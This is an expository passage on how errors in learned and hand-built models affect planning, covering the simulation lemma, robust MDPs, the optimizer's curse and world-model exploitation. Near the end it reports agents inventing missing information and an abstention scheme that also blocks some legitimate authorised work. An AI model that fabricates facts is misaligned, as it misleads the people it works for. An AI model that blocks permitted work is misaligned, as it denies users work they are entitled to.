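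### How much users will tolerate

Slack and changes to the surroundings both require users to accept slower service or do some of the work themselves. Saisubramanian reports a survey about this on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers recruited 500 people for a preliminary questionnaire, then invited 300 of them to answer questions about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and a driverless car that drove fast through potholes, making the ride bumpy, and braked harshly at stop signs. They received 183 valid responses for each system.

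Respondents would tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted the system to minimise them. They were generally willing to help, for example by giving feedback, marking out safe areas or rearranging the surroundings. They would also generally accept some loss of performance, especially from the car. Saisubramanian suggests this is because human drivers also take longer routes to avoid bumps.

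The survey supports allowing slack for minor nuisances, although saying yes in a questionnaire is easier than answering hundreds of queries from a robot. Its questions were also about harm that falls mainly on the user, in her own home or car. The pedestrian beside the puddle has no say in how much slack the car's owner allows, and no respondent answered from the pedestrian's position.

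## How much can a small error in the model cost?

Leaving a 10% chance of sliding out of the model added 6 minutes to each of the pavement robot's deliveries. A much smaller error can do more damage if the system runs for long enough, because the same small risk recurs at every step. Other errors are large but don't make the system perform any worse.

The simulation lemma puts an upper limit on the difference between the total reward a model predicts for a policy and the total the policy earns in the real world. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published it in 2002.

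### Adding up one-step errors

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses two numbers to measure a model's error. The reward error $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference between the real and modelled reward for a single step. For the transition error, the absolute differences between the real and modelled probabilities of each possible next state are added up. The transition error $\epsilon_T$ is the largest such sum for any current state. For example, if a robot has a 0.5% chance of breaking down and its model puts the chance at zero, the modelled probability of breaking down is 0.005 too low and that of carrying on is 0.005 too high, so $\epsilon_T$ is 0.01.

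Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the model has the right rewards but a transition error of 0.01. A system that earns the full reward at every step collects $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$, so every state has a value between 0 and 100. The rest takes three steps:

1. **The error in one step.** The model assigns 0.005 of the probability to the wrong next states. At worst, the right state has a value of 100 and the wrong one a value of 0, which makes a difference of $0.005 \times 100 = 0.5$. The next state is one step away, so discounting reduces this to 0.495.
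2. **The error carried forward.** The model may also misjudge the value of the next state. Let $\Delta$ be the largest misjudgement for any state. One step later it counts for $0.99\Delta$, so $\Delta \le 0.495 + 0.99\,\Delta$.
3. **The sum over the future.** Subtracting $0.99\Delta$ from both sides gives $0.01\Delta \le 0.495$, so $\Delta$ is at most 49.5. Adding 0.495 for the first step, $0.99 \times 0.495$ for the second, and so on forever gives the same number.

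In general, for a policy $\pi$ with real value $V^\pi$ and predicted value $\hat V^\pi$,

$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice in the last term, once because a wrong state can lose all future rewards and once because the error can recur at every step. The limit for merged states also contains this factor squared.

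A misjudgement of 49.5 out of 100 is more than this error can really cause. The derivation counts another 0.5% of the total probability as misplaced at every step, including probability that was already in the wrong place. After 200 steps this adds up to 100%, and after that to more than there is. Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. At least 99.5% of the overlap survives each step, so at least 37% of it remains after 200 steps. This gives a lower limit,

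$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

which is 33.1 with the numbers above.

A very simple case reaches this limit, so it can't be lowered. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every minute it works, with future points discounted by 0.99 per minute. According to its model it will work forever, so its value is 100. But the factory floor has an open shaft, and each minute the robot has a 0.5% chance of falling in, with no way to get it out. Its real value is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.995)$, or about 66.9. (Lobel and Parr put the fatal transition in the model instead of the world, but the difference is the same.) They also explain the result intuitively. Discounting by 0.99 has the same effect on the total as a 1% chance per minute that the work ends, and the shaft raises that chance to about 1.5%.

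The effect depends heavily on how far ahead the rewards count. The table shows both limits for a transition error of 0.01.

| Discount factor | Largest possible total | Limit from the original lemma | Limit from Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

In the last row the original limit is five times the largest possible total, so it tells a designer nothing.

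*Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives a version of this limit for undiscounted tasks that end after $H$ steps. If the model misplaces 0.005 of the probability at each step and no reward exceeds 1, the predicted total can be wrong by up to $0.005 \times H(H-1)/2$. That is 0.95 over 20 steps and 24.75 over 100. Doubling the length of a task therefore roughly quadruples the possible error. The shaft comes close to this limit too, since the robot would lose about 21 points to it in 100 minutes.

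These limits all assume that the model may be equally wrong everywhere. *Memphis* (2026) applies the lemma to a simulated test of an AI agent and weights each error by how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs. An error about a shaft has no effect if the robot never enters the room that contains it. But another policy may lead through that room, so a model that predicts one policy's results well may be badly wrong about another's. In the *Memphis* simulation, the makers drew some shops' details from plausible ranges because no worker had observed the real ones. An agent that deals with many such shops gets a less reliable score. The paper does not estimate the one-step errors, so its version of the lemma gives no numerical guarantee.

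### When the error costs nothing

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a forecast, but a robot can act well on an inaccurate forecast. Suppose the robot can also work on a second floor, where there is no shaft but it earns less per minute. Its model is correct about the second floor but still omits the shaft on the first. The model therefore always predicts 100 for the first floor, and the robot always works there.

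| Pay per minute on the safe floor | Value of the safe floor | Real value of the floor with the shaft | Loss from the robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 66.9 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 66.9 | 13.1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 66.9 | 32.1 |

The model has the same error in every row. In the first row, the floor with the shaft is the better place to work despite the risk, so knowing about the shaft would not have changed the choice. In the last row, the loss is almost as large as the forecast error.

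As with merged states, the loss from a decision can be twice the forecast error. In an example from *Dual-Frontier*, one action has a real reward of 2 and another has a reward of 0, but the model predicts a reward of 1 for both. A planner that breaks the tie by choosing the second action loses 2, although each estimate was off by only 1. Lobel and Parr prove that the loss can't be more than twice the error.

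A designer can also use this to check whether an error matters. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a planner still picks the best option if that option's true value beats the second best's by more than twice the largest error. The same test works with the model's values, which the designer can see. If the model predicts 20 minutes for one route and 30 for another, and neither figure is off by more than 4 minutes, the first route is certainly faster. If it predicts 20 and 22 minutes, the designer needs a better model or must accept that the chosen route could be slower, by at most 6 minutes.

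### Planning less far ahead

A designer who can't improve the model can plan with a lower discount factor than the one she uses to judge the results. With a discount factor of 0.9, a transition error of 0.01 distorts values by at most 4.3% of the largest possible total, compared with 33% at 0.99. The lower factor gives too little weight to the distant future, but the resulting plan can still turn out better than one made with the factor she uses to judge the results.

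*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains this as overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for facts about the world. Suppose a delivery robot can turn left at the first corner and save 2 minutes for certain, or turn right towards ten side streets and choose one of them. A clear side street saves 3 minutes and a blocked one saves nothing. Each is blocked half the time, so turning right saves 1.5 minutes on average. But the engineer has observed each street only three times. There is a 74% chance that at least one of the ten was clear every time. If so, her model treats that street as always clear, and the robot turns right. A planner that looks no further than the corner makes the better choice and turns left.

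Looking further ahead gives a planner more policies to choose from, and with little data some of them look good by luck. Jiang and colleagues made this precise by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward matters, so unless there are ties, exactly one policy can be optimal whatever the data. The count never falls as the discount factor rises, and for 10 states and 2 actions it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies once the factor is close enough to 1.

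They then derived a limit on the loss. Let $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ be the true discount factor, $\gamma$ the one used for planning, $n$ the number of observations of each action in each state, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that could be optimal. If the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} \;+\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

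The first term is the loss from neglecting the future, and it shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches the true factor. The second is the loss from trusting a model built from limited data, and it grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with $n$. The best $\gamma$ is usually an intermediate value that moves towards the true factor as data accumulate. The formula is no use for calculating that value, because with a true factor of 0.99 and a planning factor of 0.5, the first term alone is 98, close to the maximum possible loss of 100.

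To measure the size of the effect, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each MDP, they created 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs), with ten random actions per run. They built a model from each dataset, planned with eleven different discount factors, and calculated how well each plan would do in the true MDP. Averaged over all the MDPs, the best discount factor for planning stayed below 0.65 even with 50 runs, or about 25 observations of each action in each state. It rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual MDP.

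These MDPs probably favour short horizons because every action leads at random to one of five states, so a choice has little influence on where the system will be many steps later. A robot crossing a city is different, because its early choices can affect where it is much later. But Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a benchmark called RockSample, where the planner had an accurate simulator and was limited only by the number of simulated runs. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of runs from 5,000 to 100,000.

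A designer can choose the planning factor by cross-validation. She divides the data into, say, three parts, plans with a model built from two of them, and evaluates the plan in a model built from the third. She repeats this for each part and keeps the factor with the best average result. In the random MDPs, this came close to the best fixed factor for every amount of data. The horizon can also vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets it according to how much error the model accumulates near each state, which made learning more efficient in its experiments.

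More recent results with models learned from data are similar. *HaM-World* (2026) kept its learned models fixed and varied only the number of steps the planner looked ahead. The best number was between 6 and 14 on all four tasks. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual setting of 6, and planning took more than three times as long.

A short horizon is harmful when a system must gather information before it can act well. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that counts only rewards with one that also gives value to reducing its uncertainty. On two tasks that require several observations, the second planner's success rate was higher by 7 and 22 percentage points when the discount factor was 0.99. At 0.9 the advantage disappeared, because the benefit of the later observations was too far in the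 future to affect the plan. Heavy discounting causes a similar problem for the pavement robot, making it go fast even with a perfect model. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate, and find that it depends on features of both the rewards and the transitions.

Poor performance on long tasks may also come from how the planner measures its distance from the goal, rather than from errors that accumulate over a long horizon. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner with a learned model reached 94% of nearby goals but only 26% of goals four times as far away. When the researchers kept the model but changed this measure, success rose to 98% at both distances, so shortening the horizon would have addressed the wrong fault. However, the new measure was itself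 learned and needed an accurate model. With a different version of the model, whose predictions drifted further from reality, the planner's success rate was only 34% with the new measure, compared with 70% with a simpler one.

### Being right only about what matters

If only errors that change decisions matter, a model can be wrong about everything else. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) formalizes this idea by defining two models as value equivalent if the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives the same result in both for every policy and value function in a chosen set.

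The pavement robot could use such a model. The model would leave out slides, but going fast would take 3 minutes per stretch and going slowly 2.4, which are the true averages including time lost to slides. It is wrong about what happens on the street, but it leads to the right speed, and a planner can solve it as quickly as the faulty model, which left out slides without adjusting the times.

But the averaged model is right only for its original purpose. If the robot moves to a quiet lane where getting back from the street takes 5 minutes instead of 20, both averages are wrong, and the designer can't correct them without knowing how often the robot slides. In a model that includes slides, she would only have to change 20 minutes to 5. Like the model that left slides out, the averaged model has no action for a robot in the street.

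Grimm's argument for value equivalence is that a learned model has limited capacity, and training it to predict everything uses some of that capacity on irrelevant details. Grimm links the principle to the success of programs such as MuZero, which plans board-game moves with a learned model. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), makes the same criticism of classical methods, which ignore what the model is for. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) reaches a similar position from the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr's limit is already as low as it can be, so improvement has to come from changing what the model learns rather than from better mathematics.

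Lee and colleagues show how badly a model can do when it learns the wrong thing. Suppose two computer programs each produce a log of eleven yes-or-no entries, one that records success and ten that are irrelevant. The first program succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. The irrelevant entries are "yes" 10% of the time for the first program and 90% of the time for the second. A crude model uses a single number per program to describe all eleven entries. The best fit is their average, about 0.16 for the first program and 0.85 for the second, so the model always picks the worse program. If the same model were fitted only to the success entry, it would always pick the better one.

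Lee and colleagues' own system leaves out prediction altogether. It serves AI agents that write machine-learning programs and need to know which of two candidates will score higher without running them, which can take hours. The researchers trained a model called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs whose real scores were known. On 12,438 other pairs, it chose the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models. Some programs appeared in both sets, and on pairs where both programs were new, ForeCritic was right 71.5% of the time. All 26 test tasks also appeared in the training data, so the result does not show how well it would do on a new task.

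Lee and colleagues also prove that choosing on the basis of a prediction can't beat the best direct choice based on the same information, since a prediction adds no new evidence. This doesn't mean that a direct chooser of a given size will always do better. A system trained to answer one question is also little help when the question changes, and the pavement robot's averages have the same weakness.

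Designers often choose the model that predicts the next step most accurately. Of the three versions of a learned model compared in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the one that did this best was the worst for reaching distant goals. One possible reason is that it led the planner to commit to extreme actions. But the versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations.

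### Planning for the worst case

Value equivalence requires the designer to know which errors affect decisions. If she doesn't, she can look for a plan that performs well under all the errors she considers plausible. Suppose Route A costs 10, plus another 100 if the robot slips, and Route B always costs 18. The robot has slipped on 4 of its 80 trips along Route A, so the estimated probability of slipping is 0.05 and Route A's expected cost is 15, which is lower than Route B's. But with only 80 trips, a 95% confidence interval for the probability extends to about 0.12. At 0.12, Route A's expected cost is 22 and Route B is better.

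Robust planning chooses the policy with the best worst case, which here means Route B. An ordinary MDP requires exact probabilities, as Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out in their survey of the field. A robust MDP has a set of possible transition probabilities instead, called the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the problem as

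$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; R(\pi, P)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set and $R(\pi,P)$ is the total reward of policy $\pi$ if the true probabilities are $P$. It is like a game in which the planner first commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the probabilities that hurt it most. The designer can make the set narrower for actions she has observed more often.

If the true probability of slipping is 0.05, the robust robot's caution raises its cost from 15 to 18 on every trip. If it is 0.12, caution saves 4 per trip. More data narrow the interval, which reduces the cost of caution. With 40 slips in 800 trips, the interval extends only to about 0.07. Route A costs 17 at that probability, less than 18, so it is the robust choice again.

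Finding the worst case can itself be intractable. Grand-Clément proves this using the classic puzzle of finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. A traveller earns a reward only in the home town, and the opponent may choose where each road leads, within certain rules. The opponent does best by keeping the traveller away as long as possible, and the longest absence is a tour of all the other towns. Calculating the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, which is NP-hard to determine.

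Planners usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that the opponent can choose the probabilities for each state separately. Ordinary methods based on the Bellman equation then need only small changes. This assumption, known as rectangularity, can make a plan more cautious than the facts justify. If roadworks have closed one of two streets and nobody knows which, a planner that assumes rectangularity must also allow for both being closed.

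Without rectangularity, the best robust policy may need to take past outcomes into account. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the planner doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy that ignores the past chooses at random each time and guarantees a total reward of 2.4. Trying one action and using the result to choose later ones guarantees 4.3.

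Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, object that the world is usually not an opponent. The wind doesn't change direction because of a drone's flight plan. They also show that worst-case planning can fail to distinguish a good policy from a bad one. In their example, one action reaches a rewarding state with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.5, and another reaches it with twice that probability. In the worst case both probabilities are 0, so the actions tie, although the second is better in every other case. Their method breaks such ties by finding, among the policies with the best worst case, one that no other policy can beat in some cases without doing worse in others. This takes only slightly more computing than ordinary robust planning. It doesn't change the choice between Routes A and B, because B is strictly better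 in the worst case.

The guarantee covers only errors inside the uncertainty set, which contains different probabilities for moves between states already in the model. The designer of the pavement robot can allow for slides into the street even if none has occurred in her data, but only if the model includes the street. Robust planning can therefore steer a system towards a danger that is missing from the model. Suppose Route B passes through a gate that is locked one day in ten, which adds 60 to the cost, and the model has no gate. Route B then costs 24 on average, while Route A would have cost 15, or 22 if slipping were as likely as the designer feared at worst.

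## Do agents that learn their own models avoid the problem?

A designer who doesn't know about the locked gate can't put it in the model, but a robot that learns from its own trips may discover it. Researchers call a model learned from data a world model. It can include details a designer would overlook, but it will still have errors, and searching for the best plan tends to favour plans that depend on those errors. The planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates its result.

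### Why the best-looking option disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose the robot can choose between ten new routes that all take as long as its usual one. It estimates the time each would save, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 minute. The highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 minutes on average, so the robot expects to save about a minute and a half but saves no time. With three routes the average is 0.85 minutes, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

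Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these figures for up to ten options and gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. The planner chooses $i^*$, the option with the highest estimate, while $i'$ is the one that is really best. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

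The first step holds because no option is better than $i'$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The right-hand side is the error in one fixed estimate. That error averages zero, so the error in the chosen estimate averages zero or more.

The effect is weaker when the options really differ. If three routes save −1, 0 and 1 minutes, the robot picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the time saved by 0.54 minutes on average. The original paper gave this overestimate as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Errors that the options share also do less damage. If a fast clock makes every route look a minute too slow, the ranking stays the same.

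Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates sceptically by combining them with what the planner knew beforehand. Suppose savings on new routes vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 minute. A route with an estimated saving of 2 minutes and a standard error of 2 minutes then has an expected saving of 0.4 minutes. A route with an estimate of 1 minute and a standard error of 0.5 minutes has an expected saving of 0.8 minutes, so it is the better choice. Ben-Haim objects that it's often unclear where these prior probabilities should come from.

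### Searching for the model's mistakes

A planner with a learned model may compare thousands of options. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested a common search procedure called the cross-entropy method. The world model converts camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how actions will change them. The planner then works in rounds:

1. It draws 300 sequences of actions at random.
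2. The model predicts where each sequence would lead.
3. The planner keeps the 30 sequences whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
4. It draws 300 new sequences similar to those 30 and repeats the process, usually for 30 rounds.

Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round to see whether it really worked. In the Wall and TwoRoom tasks, the system had to move between two rooms through a door. In the Cube task, a robot arm had to move a cube.

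| Task | Success rate before the decline | Success rate after 30 rounds | Problems solved in some round that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 7% |

On the Wall task, success peaked after 11 rounds and fell to 28% after 60. The plans kept improving in the model's predictions, where their cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 over the search on all three tasks. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved in some round. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of these lost none.

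One reason is that a planner can reach situations that its model's training data rarely or never covers, where the model's predictions are poor. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that developers usually train world models on recordings of experts, whereas a planner selects any actions that improve its score, whether or not an expert would take them. The paper proposes running the planner's own action sequences, recording what really happens, and training the model further on the results.

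Forbidding actions outside the range of the training data is an obvious precaution. It raised success on the Wall task from 39% to 52% but lowered it on the other two tasks. The Cube plans mostly used ordinary actions, but combined them in ways that the model predicted wrongly. The model's own predictions could not reliably identify the bad plans either. When a plan that had stayed good was compared with one that had gone bad, the bad one had the higher predicted cost only 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, barely better than chance.

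Tian and colleagues had more success with a consistency check. They trained a small network to infer the actions taken between two consecutive predicted states. If the inferred actions don't match the planned ones, the plan receives a penalty. Since the model makes one prediction for every five actions, and many sequences of five lead to the same place, the check compares only their sums. The check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. But part of the problem on Wall came from training data in which the recorded positions didn't match the images. A model trained further on corrected data reached 82%.

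A planner sometimes does better by averaging candidate action sequences than by choosing the one with the lowest predicted cost. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) compared the predicted and real costs of 30 candidates in each of 336 combinations of task and model. The median rank correlation was 0.53, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the third of cases with the weakest correlation, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in 42 of 112, while the average of the candidates succeeded in 86. Even in the third with the strongest correlation, the average succeeded in 80 and the lowest-cost candidate in 66. About half of the squared prediction error was the same for all the candidates in a task, so it didn't affect which one was chosen. The rest was almost as large as the real differences between candidates.

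### Shorter predictions and second opinions

A planner looks several steps ahead by feeding the model's predictions back into the model. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout, and errors accumulate along it, as in the simulation lemma. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) therefore kept rollouts short in *When to Trust Your Model*. Their program starts each rollout from a state the system has actually visited, predicts a few steps, and uses many of these short rollouts to train a policy.

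On simulated walking robots, this method learned much faster than methods without a model. On a four-legged robot called Ant, it needed 300,000 real steps to reach a level that a leading method without a model reached after 3 million. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but rollouts of a single step kept much of the benefit. The model was still accurate enough to predict 200 steps, yet training on such long rollouts gave worse results, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. (Taken literally, Janner and colleagues' first theoretical guarantee favoured a length of zero, meaning no model at all. They justified using one by measuring how well it predicted the results of new policies.)

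Janner and colleagues also trained an ensemble, which is several models trained on different samples of the same data, and picked one at random for each prediction. A policy then gains little from an error that only one of the models makes. On Hopper, predicted rewards closely matched real ones, and on the other tasks the models tended to underestimate the real rewards, so the policies did not seem to be exploiting errors. Because the method combined an ensemble with short runs of predictions, these results don't show how much each contributed. Short runs are not enough by themselves, because the plans that went wrong in Tian and colleagues' tests were only five predictions long.

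A model can also be accurate in some states and inaccurate in others, and a fixed rollout length doesn't account for this. The method in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) estimates where the model is accurate enough and continues a rollout only while it stays in those states.

A planner can also use disagreement within an ensemble as a warning. Suppose five models predict 12, 13, 13, 13 and 14 minutes for a familiar route, and 4, 8, 10, 16 and 22 for a new one. The new route has the lower average, 12 minutes against 13. If the planner adds the standard deviation of the predictions to each average as a penalty, the totals are 18.3 for the new route and 13.6 for the familiar one, so it chooses the familiar one. Like Smith and Winkler's remedy, this penalty favours options the system knows well, so it can discourage the exploration that would improve its other predictions.

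Such penalties work only if the agent can recognise where its model is unreliable. Five models trained in a simulator without ambulances will all predict a clear road even when an ambulance is approaching. In Tian and colleagues' tests, a standard measure of novelty, the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example, did no better than chance. The planner had selected plans whose predicted final states looked normal, but the actual final states were different.

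### Better predictions without better behaviour

Developers usually train a world model to predict what happens next and then use it to earn rewards or reach goals. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named and measured the gap between these two aims. They collected 1,000 models for a task in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. They compared each model's likelihood, the probability it assigned to what actually happened, with the reward the system earned by planning with it. Better predictions tended to go with higher rewards on data from expert runs, but there was no clear relationship on data covering the full range of situations.

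They also deliberately altered a pole-balancing model that had earned a reward of 176, close to expert level. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood, which measures prediction accuracy, slightly improved. The planned actions remained much the same except at one moment, when a small error in the model led the planner to push the cart the wrong way. Because the likelihood is averaged over thousands of predictions, an error at one critical moment hardly changes it.

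Lambert and colleagues proposed a fix that gives more weight to situations near the best path. It helped when there was little data, but the designer has to know the best path in advance.

More recent models have the same problem. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a platform for testing world models, reports that the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. Most models' success rates also dropped sharply after mild changes to the scene's appearance.

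In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, good predictions didn't help the planner because its measure of distance from the goal was faulty. The model predicted well up to 75 steps ahead, three times as far as the planner looked. But the distance measure stopped rising at about 80 units from the goal and fell beyond about 120, so moving away could look like progress. In 26 of 37 failures on distant goals, the system ended farther from the goal than it had started. The paper also claims that, across four versions of the model, those with more accurate predictions succeeded less often on these goals. Its table doesn't support this, because it gives the accuracy of only three versions, and the least successful of those was not the most accurate.

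Learned models can still be useful for planning. In *Learning Action-Conditional and Object-Centric Gaussian Splatting World Models for Rigid Objects* (2026), a robot that planned with a learned model succeeded in 79% of trials on one object-pushing task and 74% on another. A simple rule, moving towards the object farthest from its goal, succeeded in 14% of trials on the second task.

However, an agent's success does not always show that its learned model helped. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested this by replacing the trained predictor with one that had random settings. With clear images, a robot closed a door in 27 of 30 trials using the random predictor and 28 using the trained one. When snow obscured the images, a later version of the system succeeded in 28 trials with the trained predictor and none with the random one.

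Models that generate realistic video can still get the physics wrong. *The Flip Test* (2026) tested 11 of them on pairs of scenes that differ in a small detail with a large effect, such as whether a ball can pass through a pipe. In one pair, seven models let the ball drop through in both scenes, so a planner couldn't use them to avoid the blocked pipe. On the simulated scenes, the best average score on any type of task was 13.3%.

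Models for robots may also predict that an action will succeed when it would fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a repair that raised the detection rate from 53% to 70% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the test cases were also in the training data. Using the repaired model to choose between actions did not produce a statistically significant improvement in the robot's success.

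### Language models as planners and predictors

A language model can write the planning model, which lists the facts, preconditions and effects that a conventional planner uses to search for a plan. The planner can guarantee that the plan is correct for this planning model, but it can't add anything missing from it. If the language model omits the robot's need for a charged battery, the plan can fail just as it could if a human designer had forgotten it.

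Other systems have a language model predict the results of actions directly, so an agent can consider an action without taking it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does this in seven kinds of digital environment, predicting, for example, what a website will display after a click. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) measures errors in such predictions with a "hallucinated-state rate", the share of predicted facts that are false. Even rare errors add up over a long plan. If each step has a 2% chance of an error and the errors are independent, a 50-step plan has a 64% chance of at least one. An agent that checks the real result after each step can correct its course, but the check comes too late if the step permanently deleted a file.

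Better predictions don't reliably make language agents act better either. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained some agents to predict the real result of each action and others to predict the result of a different action. In three settings, training on the wrong results lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3% to 61.6%, but success at the first attempt differed by only 0.51% to 2.75%. Correct knowledge of what actions do therefore contributed little to any gain from this training. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) instead has the agent state what it is unsure about and builds the training material from that. This method consistently worked better than ordinary prediction training in tests limited to text environments and one family of models.

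An agent can also use its uncertainty to decide when to test an outcome instead of predicting it. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts whether a machine-learning program will run cleanly or fail with a particular error, and uses its confidence in that prediction to decide whether to actually run the program. The system also uses the predicted chance of a clean run to choose between candidate programs, which exposes it to the optimizer's curse, because it is more likely to choose programs whose chances it overestimates.

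Actions with lasting consequences call for a stricter rule. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that training and evaluation reward agents for going ahead when they should ask. They cite tests in which even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, sometimes by inventing missing information. Their alternative is "informed abstention", which blocks the next action in three situations:

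- Required information is missing. A request to "give Sarah a bonus", for example, doesn't specify which Sarah or how much.
- The agent can't confirm the current state, such as whether its last action worked. It makes one limited check and hands the task to a person if that does not settle the matter.
- The action would create a serious commitment that the user has not explicitly approved.

In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, this precaution blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. It also interfered with some legitimate work, with usability of 75% to 92% on authorised tasks. The triggers depend on the requirements of each operation instead of the model's general confidence, which helps when an agent is confidently wrong. But someone must first specify those requirements, and may leave one out.

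### Agents without an explicit model

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that a sufficiently general agent can't avoid these errors by having no model. Many systems do learn directly which action to take in each situation, without predicting what will happen. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need an internal copy, but the 2025 proof rules this out for such general agents.

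Their theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, its probabilities never change, the agent sees the state fully, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. It must also be competent at goals made up of as many as $n$ successive steps, such as "reach the corner, then the door". Competent means that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then calculate each transition probability $P$ to within

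$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof treats the agent's choices between goals as bets. For example, we could ask the pavement robot to go fast on the same stretch 100 times and to choose, by its first action, between the goal of sliding at most $k$ times and the goal of sliding more than $k$ times. If the robot is perfectly competent, it picks the likelier goal. With a true probability of 0.1, it bets on "more than $k$" up to $k=9$ and on "at most $k$" from 10 upwards. We can estimate the probability from the value of $k$ at which it switches, even if the robot has never represented that probability as a number.

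The theorem doesn't require an accurate model of rare events. With $n=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the allowed error for a probability of 0.1 is 0.045. For a danger that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, the allowed error is 0.0015, fifteen times the true probability. An agent can therefore stay within the theorem's error limit while acting as if the danger did not exist. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes dead ends such as the climber's fatal fall.

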